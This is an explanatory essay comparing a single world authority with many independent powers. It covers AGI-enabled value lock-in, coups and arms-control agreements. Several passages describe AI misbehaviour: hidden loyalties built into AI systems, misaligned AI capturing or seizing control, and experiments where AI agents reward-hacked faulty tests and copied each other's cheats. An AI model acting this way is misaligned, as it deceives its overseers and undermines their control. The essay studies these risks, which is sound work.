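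Kant expected a bad world order to end, though in a terrible way. His argument was more convincing when a ruler might wait months for news from a distant province. Cheap surveillance and obedient machines could keep a modern despotism from collapsing. Messages between stars would still take years, but the authority could program its instructions into the machines that govern distant colonies.

Kant also warned against judging a constitution by the quality of one ruler. Titus and Marcus Aurelius were excellent Roman emperors, but Domitian and Commodus, who were already known to be unfit, succeeded them. A singleton that begins with a wise ruler has the same problem unless its constitution can keep bad successors out.

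Kant thought a world republic was right in theory but expected states to reject it, so he settled for a growing alliance of free states that would prevent war without governing its members. He admitted that war could always break out again. Despotism, he wrote, brings peace "on the graveyard of freedom", and he hoped that peace would instead come from a balance among vigorous competitors.

### Forces that rulers can turn inward

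An authority that means well may still need powerful forces to hold its territory. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković argues that such forces make totalitarianism more likely because rulers can use them against their own citizens. He compares a civilization that expands across the galaxy with a compact one that stays near its home star and concentrates on using its resources well. Both could become totalitarian, but he thinks the expanding one is somewhat more at risk because of its massive military and colonizing forces, a difference he calls a "weak imbalance".

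The argument is about expansion, so it applies to independent powers as well as singletons. Rival empires would probably need larger forces in total than a single authority, and each ruler would face the same temptation. But if one empire turned its army on its own people, the others might intervene or take in refugees.

Ćirković also quotes the philosopher David Hume, who thought that neighbouring states limit both power and authority. He observed that a popular opinion spreads less easily across borders because it eventually reaches a state where people hold different prejudices. Independent states can therefore protect people from shared mistakes as well as from tyrants.

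### How values could last for millions of years

Even without foreign enemies, past rulers had no way to make their successors share their values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove this obstacle and make value lock-in possible. An institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. To do so, it would have to store its values without loss, act on them without drift, and prevent disruption.

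**Storing values.** A written constitution records only a small part of what its founders thought. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would say about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, an institution could preserve an entire mind and consult it about new cases. The mind might be a copy of a human brain running on a computer, or an AI that had spent a long time learning exactly what the founders meant.

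Computers can protect such a mind from damage by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that most copies are wrong is then about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 80 million with nine. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also have to keep copies far apart. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate effort could then destroy them all.

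An AI that governs a changing world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its values, even if the original ones are stored perfectly. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and the same may be true of AGI.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. If a difficult case came up, the institution could restart the original AI, which would have had no time to drift, and ask it to decide. It could start many copies, explain the case to each in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. AIs doing routine work could return regularly to an earlier, well-tested state. If an AI had to think about a research problem for years, copies that had spent much less time on it could supervise the work, and each new design would need their approval.

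If some argument kept persuading the AIs to abandon the founders' values, the institution could stop them from hearing it. It could even halt progress in philosophy altogether. Values that would be rejected if examined could then last indefinitely because nobody was allowed to examine them, whether they came from a tyrant or from an honest mistake.

**Preventing disruption.** Natural disasters would be a minor threat to the institution. An asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption endangers humanity mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy. The institution could spread to other stars before the sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

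People and other AIs could be a greater threat, and the institution might assign one loyal AI to watch each of them. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year, around six times the world's present output per person. If the price fell to a hundredth of that, watching everyone would cost about 6% of output. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade.

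Finnveden and colleagues think that far less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It might not need to censor anyone, because speech alone couldn't threaten it.

### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on alignment, which means making AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only a relatively easy version of this. The AIs could be about as capable as humans, and their makers could spend enormous effort checking them, because a dominant institution could ban any competitor that skipped the checks. If nobody solves even this version, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AIs would probably end up ruling the world, so humanity would not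 return to politics as usual.

The argument also assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. According to the paper, it could gain this dominance if a large majority of the world's powers agreed to set it up. The paper doesn't show that a smaller group could win the same position by force.

In "AGI and Lock-in," Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that lock-in is feasible, and mostly leave open how likely it is. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could avoid new challenges by letting everything stagnate. They are less sure that anyone could rule out every source of drift. They think a society that lasts trillions of years is more likely than not to be feasible, and at least plausible enough to deserve a probability of 20%.

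Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, is more sceptical of lasting lock-in. He argues that it would require a power with stable values to take over everywhere. The only scenario he thinks comes close is a single AI improving so fast that it leaves everyone else behind, which he doubts will happen. He also expects any ruler of Earth's civilization to face competition from aliens in about a billion years, so its rule wouldn't last forever.

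Finnveden and colleagues also regard aliens as the most likely source of disruption. Aliens could limit how much of the universe a bad singleton controlled, but that would be little comfort to people who had to live under it for a billion years. Hanson's doubt about a sudden takeover is more important here. If Hanson is right, lock-in is less likely, although states could still merge gradually into a union that later became permanent.

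### How soon could someone gain lasting control?

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) argues that events within our lifetimes could shape the very long-term future. He guesses that about a third of the variance in how good the future might be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. When he wrote, forecasts on the site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

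Rulers could gain permanent control even if they lacked the technology for it when they took power. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are secure for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether the leaders can keep power indefinitely depends on how fast their risk of losing it falls. Suppose the first stage of their rule lasts ten years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and they have a 10% chance of losing power in each. They would have about a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which would take just over 10,000 years. If the risk instead started at 10% and halved with every stage, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. The best time to remove them would be near the beginning, when their control might still look temporary.

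Leaders could also have respectable reasons for taking the first steps. Rapid progress in AI could put biological weapons within many people's reach, and widespread surveillance might help prevent an attack, but it would also help the leaders stay in power. If medicine let them live indefinitely, they would also have a selfish reason to hold on to power for much longer.

A lasting dictatorship would not need Soviet-style terror or surveillance if its subjects sincerely approved of it. MacAskill expects that most of the beings created after AGI will be AIs whose preferences someone has chosen, and that parents or governments may eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children as well. A ruler could then fill the world with willing subjects, leaving no dissatisfied population to start a revolt.

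*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group gain control. A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey him personally. A developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that appeared to serve the public. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons and break into their opponents' computers. Hidden loyalties could be especially hard to remove if the disloyal systems helped build and check their successors.

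Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely such a coup is. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance that the head of an AI company uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. They think the chance is higher if we include takeovers by small groups. These are personal guesses, and they don't cover how long the dictator would stay in power.

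After a coup in one country, other countries may be able to contain or reverse it. But if that country is far enough ahead in AI, the coup could create a singleton. Keeping the world divided therefore protects people only as long as no power becomes strong enough to defeat the rest.

### Stability can protect good institutions too

The methods that could preserve a dictatorship could also preserve elections, basic rights or a ban on weapons that could destroy civilization. Finnveden and colleagues point out that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. They suggest an institution that resists all changes except the kinds its founders endorse, such as those decided by vote or reached through moral reflection. An AGI could make sure that elections are held and leave the choice of winner to the voters.

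MacAskill gives the example of the United States Constitution, which has helped some of its founders' liberal values survive in modified form for more than 250 years. Judges have to guess what James Madison or Alexander Hamilton would have thought about a modern case. Under an AGI-enforced constitution, they could consult an AI that had preserved the founders' views in detail. This would be an improvement in some cases but not others, since later generations have rejected some of what the founders believed.

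A decentralized order can also become permanent. If it is much easier to defend a star system than to conquer one, the groups that first settle the stars may be able to keep them indefinitely. Some of these groups could be dictatorships, and no neighbour would be able to free their subjects. Finnveden and colleagues also count it as lock-in if independent groups spread in different directions until they can never coordinate again. Avoiding a singleton would therefore make it less likely that everyone ended up under the same bad values, but it would not guarantee that the future could still be changed.

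### Would rulers change their minds?

A ruler with the power to lock in their values might not want to use it, since perhaps almost nobody would want to set up an institution they couldn't change later. Finnveden and colleagues also leave open the possibility that most people would reach similar moral conclusions if they thought for long enough. If so, it might matter much less who ruled, as long as the ruler was willing to do that thinking.

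Dictators may be among the least willing to correct a mistaken world order. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against criticism. A dictator could ignore criticism, and a fanatical one might even use future technology to ensure that no evidence could ever change his mind.

How people come to power also matters. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that we should expect a person who has seized control of the world to have much worse values than average. MacAskill similarly expects would-be dictators to be more prone than other people to sadism, narcissism and psychopathy.

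Suppose that 90% of people would use absolute power to reflect and would eventually give it up, while 10% would entrench themselves. If people in the second group were twenty times as likely to seize power, they would make up about 69% of the people who did. It is therefore more reasonable to hope that rulers will reflect when many people have chosen the government than when it began with a coup.

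### Correcting honest mistakes

A world government could do great harm without being tyrannical. It might, for example, wrongly conclude that digital minds can't suffer and allow people to mistreat trillions of them. The voters and officials responsible could be sincere, and might want to stop as soon as they understood their mistake.

The rulers of a mistaken world order would have to discover their mistakes before they could correct them. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news because it can look like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world government that protected free inquiry would have a much better chance of discovering its errors, including errors in its moral views.

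Even a free world government would have no other countries to learn from. Caplan points out that when governments try different policies side by side, people can see which ones work. A singleton could keep some of this benefit by letting its regions govern themselves and people move between them. It would have to tolerate regions whose policies the majority believed were wrong, since some of those policies might turn out to be right.

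The ability to design new people could remove another source of correction. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances partly because older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. MacAskill suggests the same may be true of morality. If parents or governments could make sure the next generation agreed with them, a common moral error could become permanent even in a democracy with free speech, because there might be nobody inclined to disagree.

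A permanent mistake does far more damage than a temporary one. If an error destroys a tenth of the value a civilization would otherwise produce each year, and people correct it after 200 years, a civilization that lasts a million years loses only 0.002% of its total value, compared with 10% if nobody ever corrects it.

One precaution is to make early decisions expire. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. As with a promise to renegotiate control of an AGI project, something would have to enforce the expiry date even if the leaders resisted, perhaps an AGI built for that purpose.

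The rules for changing the constitution would be just as important. If a bare majority could change anything, a popular leader would need to win only one vote to abolish elections. If every change needed 90% support, slightly more than a tenth of the voters could keep a mistake in place indefinitely. The founders could set a very high threshold for ending elections or punishing dissent and a low one for everything else. Most mistakes would then be easy to correct, but a mistake in the protected rules could last as long as the singleton did.

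## Is one centre of control more fragile than many?

When a singleton makes a mistake, everyone bears the consequences. If one of several independent powers fails, the others may survive and help repair the damage, but a disaster can also start in more places. Whether one centre is more fragile than many depends mainly on how far a single failure spreads.

### Two opposite cases

Suppose that each centre of control has a 10% chance of failing over some long period, through collapse, capture or a terrible mistake, and that the failures are independent. A singleton then has a 10% chance of disaster.

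Ten centres could be far safer than one or far more dangerous. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of failing. If civilization ends only when all ten fail, the chance of disaster is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If any single failure is enough to end civilization, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of disaster is about 65%.

Many real dangers would fall in between. If civilization could survive losing one centre but not two, the chance of disaster would be about 26%. If it could survive losing two but not three, the chance would be 7%. On these numbers, ten centres are safer than one only if civilization can survive losing two of them.

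Engineers use the term common-cause failure for an event that disables supposedly separate parts at the same time. The table adds a 5% chance of such a failure, a shock that destroys every centre, however many there are.

| Number of centres | Disaster if all must fail | The same, with the shock | Disaster if one failure is enough | The same, with the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10% | 14.5% |
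| 2 | 1% | 6% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 27% | 31% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 5% | 65% | 67% |

If the system fails only when every centre fails, almost all the risk to a system of ten centres comes from the shock. The second centre provides most of the protection, and centres beyond the third add almost none.

The type of shock also matters. A plague or an asteroid could strike under any world order, but a war between the ten centres could not happen under a singleton. If the whole 5% risk came from such a war, a singleton would be safer if its own chance of failing were below 5%.

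Having many centres doesn't by itself reduce the average loss. If each of the ten governs a tenth of civilization, the average loss without the shock is a tenth of the whole, the same as for a singleton. The advantage of many centres is that survivors can rebuild what the others lost.

### Technologies that make one failure enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably solve global coordination problems,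 and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

A single failure of policing could devastate civilization only if a technology were extremely destructive and within reach of many actors. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Each bomber might destroy only one city, so devastating civilization would take many attacks. He also imagines a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. With such a weapon, one state that failed to police its territory would endanger everyone.

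Not every danger in his paper works this way. Severe global warming would come from countless small contributions. A physics experiment might destroy the planet unexpectedly, and a world authority that saw no danger would have approved it too. A single authority would help more if people suspected the danger but were racing each other. Bostrom supposes that the builders of the first atomic bomb had found a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have tested it anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

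Merging ten states into one wouldn't reduce the number of people who want to release a plague. If the new government policed its ten provinces no better than the old states did, the chance of disaster would still be 65%. A singleton would reduce that risk only by improving policing where it was weakest, which it could do even if the local authorities objected.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, replied that he had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He also warned against basing policy on extreme but very unlikely cases.

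The danger that one star system could ruin a whole galaxy is an extreme case of this kind. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that only very effective governance could prevent it. With a billion independent star systems, the risk from each would have to be about one in ten billion to keep the total risk near 10%.

One objection in the replies to the post is that a civilization able to use even one star's energy would be nearly impossible to destroy unless current physics is badly wrong. Another is that distance and the expansion of space would protect some settlements. The case for a galactic authority therefore depends heavily on speculative physics.

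### Unified China and divided Europe

China and Europe provide a historical comparison between one centre and many, though on a much smaller scale than a singleton. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) ask why China was usually one empire while Europe remained divided after the fall of Rome, and what difference this made.

Their model treats a continent as a line with people spread evenly along it. One or two rulers tax the people, choose capitals and build armies, which grow weaker with distance from the capital. Invaders may come from one end or both. If the rulers leave too many people unprotected, a revolution overthrows them.

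Without outside enemies, a single empire spends nothing on its army, while two states still arm against each other, so unity eliminates all of this waste. But an empire that faces invaders protects only as many people as it must to prevent a revolution. Two rival states protect at least as many, because the armies they built against each other can also fight invaders. Some military spending that looks wasteful can therefore provide insurance against invasion.

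The direction of the threat matters too. Suppose it takes one unit of military strength to stop an invasion at the frontier, an army loses one unit on the march from the centre to a frontier, and an army's cost is the square of its strength. An empire that guards both ends of the continent from a central capital needs two units, at a cost of 4. Two states with capitals near their own frontiers need one unit each, at a total cost of 2. If only one end is in danger, the empire can move its capital there and defend itself with one unit, at a cost of 1. China's main threat came from the northern steppe, and its capital was at Beijing or Chang'an, both towards that frontier, for 84% of the time it was united.

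Taxes give a rough idea of what unity saved. In 1750, they averaged about 58 grams of silver per person in the European states studied and 12 grams in China. That was 27% of the cost of bare subsistence in Europe and 6% in China. Some of the money paid for things other than defence, so the difference can't all be counted as conflict waste.

China had fewer wars, but they were more destructive. Before 1750, five wars in China may each have killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe. During the Mongol conquest, China's population fell by about 30 million, to 75 million. The fall of the Mongol dynasty may have reduced it by up to another quarter. Europe had only one continent-wide population collapse after Rome fell, caused by the Black Death, which spread across political borders.

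China also recovered from repeated collapses, and a single authority ruled it for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. Ko and colleagues suspect that the lasting damage was to technology. When knowledge exists mainly in people's heads, a society loses it quickly in a disaster and regains it slowly. A civilization that stores its knowledge on computers in many places would be less vulnerable to this loss.

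The comparison can't separate the effects of unity from those of China's dangerous neighbours. Ko and colleagues assume that the united continent faces the more severe threat. But population swings looked similar at both ends of Eurasia when both had empires, before 400, and when both were divided, from 400 to 600. They diverged only after China had become mostly united and Europe mostly divided, which suggests that unity was a cause. However, these population estimates are rough and often a century or more apart.

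A true singleton would have no enemy like the Mongols within reach. The Chinese record is more relevant to a world government that could still collapse through rebellion, as the Tang dynasty nearly did after the general An Lushan revolted in 755.

### Are many centres really independent?

Ten governments with different laws could still rely on AI systems with the same weaknesses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Likely reasons include overlapping training data and similar training methods.

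If two centres each had a 10% chance of failing, and their failures had a correlation of 0.8, both would fail about 8% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

Forecasting errors may exaggerate the problem, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they reason separately. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that models may agree because some questions are easy and others hard. Nobody has measured how closely catastrophic failures of advanced AI would be correlated.

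Failures can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 AI agents, with the predictions and analysis fixed beforehand. The agents were given programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and were told not to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat listed as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

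Catching the cheats was not enough to stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These experiments are limited evidence about world orders. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, most experiments used a single model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all of them followed the rule. Still, the experiments show that AI systems that behave well alone can fail together once they share their work.

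Failures that spread between centres can cancel the benefit of having a spare. Suppose two centres each have a 10% chance of failing independently, and a failure at one spreads to the other half the time. The chance of losing both is then 10%, the same as the chance of losing a single centre that has no spare.

Cutting the links between centres would stop warnings as well as contagion. When honest agents in Vaid's networks warned their neighbours about the faulty test, cheating after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

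### Who could capture the centre?

Bostrom calls a world government a possible "single point of failure", because a faction or pernicious ideology that captured it might never allow an alternative. A single centre can concentrate its guards in one place, but it is also a target for anyone who wants to rule the world.

A misaligned AI could also capture a single centre of control. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good ruler. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and humans might survive with their help, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer this outcome, but they warn that humanity could become a casualty if the AIs kept fighting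 each other.

The example assumes that each AGI's alignment is independent of the others'. If developers all used similar methods, the AGIs might turn out mostly aligned or mostly misaligned. If the chance of their being mostly aligned were 10%, a large population of AGIs would be little safer than one.

A captured centre might also conquer the rest. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leading AI wins if it can prepare an attack before its rival has caught up and built a defence. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the rival is 15 days behind, and a defence takes 3 days, the rival is ready on day 18 and survives. If the rival is 60 days behind and an attack takes only 6 days, the leader wins easily. A faction would then need to capture only the leading centre. If there were ten centres and any one of them could defeat the others by striking first, a faction could take over the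 world by capturing any of the ten.

### Would a world without rivals stagnate?

A civilization that stops inventing may be unable to cope with new dangers. Ko and colleagues quote Jared Diamond's argument that Europe's many small states were competing centres of innovation, while in China a single despot could halt innovation and repeatedly did. They also cite a growth model by Lagerlöf in which unity lets ideas benefit a larger population, but division gives rulers more incentive to innovate.

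China was the most economically developed region of the world for much of history, so unity evidently didn't prevent progress. Ko and colleagues put more weight on interruptions from invasion and political collapse. If they are right, a singleton that avoided collapse might keep advancing without rivals. But it could stagnate even if nothing threatened it, if Diamond is right, unless its constitution prevented its leaders from stopping research everywhere.

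### Can a singleton keep spare parts?

A singleton has one highest authority, but it could still maintain several food reserves, power systems and research institutes, each able to work if the others failed. This would protect it well against accidents and natural disasters.

Spare armies are more dangerous. Ko and colleagues argue that empires with several armies of similar strength either behaved like separate states or broke apart. The Tang emperor gave his frontier governors more power so that they could respond faster to attacks, and An Lushan, the strongest of them, rebelled. In Rome, Diocletian divided power among four emperors with four capitals. The arrangement collapsed soon after he retired, and the civil wars that followed ended only when Constantine reunited the empire in 324. To prevent such conflicts, a ruler must keep the central army stronger than any other, but then whoever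 captures that army can take over the whole empire.

AI commanders might make spare armies safer. If they were all copies of one loyal system, they might never rebel, but they would share its flaws, and comparing the copies would not reveal them. Different systems would be less likely to fail together. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while several other models usually copied the cheat. But the authority would have to check each system's loyalty separately, and one of them might resist legitimate orders as well as bad ones.

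Independent powers don't automatically have this diversity either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that a task can have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but that standard training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it. Ten governments that all bought the best available model could be less diverse than a singleton that required its departments to use different ones.

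## Can independent powers save as much by agreement?

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes three conditions that could each keep competition between powers in check: a world government, strong coordination among powers that remain independent, and a defence advantage so strong that each society can safely ignore its rivals. Assadi finds it hard to see how a world with none of them could avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes it in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

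His main historical example is farming. A given area of land feeds more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Nobody chose this outcome, and nobody at the time could have organized the whole world to prevent it.

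Assadi uses the three conditions to set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that no world government will form, a 60% chance that coordination will then be too weak, and a 50% chance that defence won't be strong enough either. If an evolutionary future is certain when none of the conditions holds, those estimates imply a probability of at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%, assuming humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI. Assadi gives no estimate of his own. He argues only that you would have to be very confident that at least one condition will hold to dismiss the possibility.

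### When competition changes what people want

Competition can change the competitors as well as use up their resources, as in Bostrom's scenarios of minds that lose their consciousness or their leisure. Assadi adds that if the best-performing digital minds multiply, they might come to enjoy their work more or to fear underperforming more. Even if the competition later ended and the surviving minds could choose the future freely, they would choose it with values that competition had given them.

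Such changes are not waste from conflict, and they are harder to prevent by agreement than an arms race. A treaty that limits missiles saves money but leaves every country free to design more obsessive workers. A treaty to prevent that would have to regulate the design of minds, and inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can examine what a mind wants.

Assadi admits that many countries keep practices that seem to hold them back. For example, they restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. But people today live far enough above subsistence to tolerate such choices, and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate inefficient institutions. If growth and invention eventually slow down, competition could have much more influence.

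### How an agreement can hold without an enforcer

Some groups manage a shared resource without any authority forcing them to. Assadi cites an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in which the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, agreed in the 1970s to limit the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved over one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers themselves watched for cheating. Assadi also gives an international example, the successful campaign to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

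Neither group of cheats could have conquered the others. A fisher who took someone else's spot gained one day's catch, and the Turkish police would presumably have stepped in if the dispute had turned violent. Rival military powers have more to gain from cheating, and there is no higher authority to step in if they fight.

They can still punish each other by ending the agreement. In the earlier example of two equal rivals, each has 50 units of butter a year if both arm freely and 90 if both limit their arms to 10. A cheat gets about 121. If the other side responds the next year by arming freely again, the cheat gains 31 units in the first year and loses 40 in every later year. Cheating is then worthwhile only for a rival that values each year's income at less than about 44% of the previous year's. If the other side needs three years to discover the cheating and rearm, the threshold rises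 to about 76%. Inspections therefore help even if inspectors can't punish anyone, because they shorten how long a cheat can gain.

An agreement like this would save 40 of the 50 units that each rival would otherwise waste. A singleton could do better only if it used less than 10 units per rival to keep order.

Fin Moorhouse sets out the conditions for such an arrangement in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Each side must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities, both must care enough about the future, and no single breach can be decisive. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If one year of cheating can permanently disarm the other side, that side can't punish the cheat later.

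### What nuclear arms control saved

The United States and Russia kept agreed limits on their long-range nuclear weapons for decades with no higher authority over them. The START I treaty of 1991 capped each side at 6,000 warheads. Its eventual successor, New START, allowed 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles, submarine launchers and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *CBO Report Strengthens Case for New START Extension*. Forethought notes that such treaties relied on satellites and on-site inspections for verification. A separate treaty limited missile defences so that each side would remain vulnerable and have less to gain from breaking the deal.

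It is hard to tell how much money the limits saved, because nobody knows what the two countries would have built without them. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated what it would cost the Defense Department to expand its forces if New START lapsed (reported in Breaking Defense, 2020).

| US response to the end of the treaty | One-time cost |
|---|---|
| Keep current plans | Nothing |
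| Expand to the 3,000–3,500 warheads of START II, which never took effect | $100 million to $172 billion |
| Expand to the 6,000 warheads of START I | $88 billion to $439 billion |

Maintaining the largest expansion could cost another $28 billion a year, bringing the ten-year total to as much as $719 billion. CBO (2023) projected that existing plans for U.S. nuclear forces would cost $756 billion from 2023 to 2032. So the treaty may have saved the United States anywhere from nothing to nearly half of what it would otherwise have spent on nuclear weapons.

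Even on the most favourable estimate, about $75 billion a year remained. Each side's only protection against a breach was its own arsenal, so neither could safely go much lower. A singleton could in principle remove most of this cost too.

Verification can also save money by preventing mistakes. CBO's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) lists a "real or perceived buildup" by the other side as one possible reason for expansion. If neither side can see what the other is doing, both may pay to match weapons that don't exist.

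New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

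China has less reason to accept limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. An equal cap of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China more than double its arsenal, while caps proportional to present stockpiles would limit it to about an eighth of what each rival had. The three countries' leaders met in November 2026 and agreed that nuclear war must never be fought. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they made no commitments to reduce their arsenals and set no date for further talks.

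The treaty thus worked as long as both sides wanted it, and neither could make the other renew it. The growing strength of a third power also made the old terms less attractive to at least one of them.

### Could technology make promises stronger?

Assadi discusses several inventions that might help, including zero-knowledge proofs. The United States, for example, can't easily prove that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack, because the proof might show an enemy where its weapons are. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If someone could adapt the method to facts about weapons, rivals might be able to agree on who would win a war without giving away their secrets.

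Rivals could also put money in escrow with a third party, and any rival that cheated would lose its deposit. In the earlier example, a deposit of 35 units would outweigh the 31 that a cheat could gain. But a deposit can't deter a power that expects to win everything, including the deposit.

Another possibility is a "treaty bot", a robot that rivals build together to enforce their agreement. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how one side could rig such a robot. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest to expert judges but secretly favoured one side. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead. A country that used it could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

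Assadi isn't convinced by writers who expect advanced AI systems to cooperate easily because they could show each other their code and prove that they will keep their promises. If these systems resemble today's neural networks, they may find their own workings about as hard to read or change as we find our brains. Technology might also make deception easier, so he thinks it's too early to be confident about whether it will help honest or deceptive systems more.

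### What held the European Union together

The European Union went further than a treaty that only limits weapons. Forethought describes how its early members gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies. One explicit aim was to make conflict less thinkable by making the members depend on each other. A country that depends on its neighbours has less to gain by attacking them, so its promise to keep the peace is more credible even if nobody enforces it.

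The European Union has some central authority, since its court can fine governments that break the common rules. But it has no army that could stop a member from leaving, as Britain did in 2020, so it isn't a small singleton.

The Union also developed under outside protection. Most members belong to NATO, and for decades American troops and nuclear weapons helped to defend them. This made it easier for neighbours to stop arming against each other, so it is harder to tell how much of the peace the Union itself produced. Such protection depends on the protector's politics. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that Donald Trump's growing closeness to Vladimir Putin has raised new questions among America's allies. A worldwide union would have no outside protector, though it would also have no outside enemies unless aliens came within reach.

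It can be hard to tell a close union from a government. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. If independent powers needed common courts and taxes, and eventually a common army, to keep their agreements, they might have to become a singleton to save as much as one would.

### Deals before anyone knows who will win

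Powers may find it easier to agree while none of them knows who will win. Moorhouse supposes that the US and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive lead through AGI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Alternatively, they could agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

The deal's appeal depends on how much each side values extra resources. Moorhouse assumes that every tenfold increase is worth the same amount, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble gives each side a 50% chance of four such increases and a 50% chance of none. On average that is worth two increases, or a guaranteed 100 units, and the deal offers fifty times as much.

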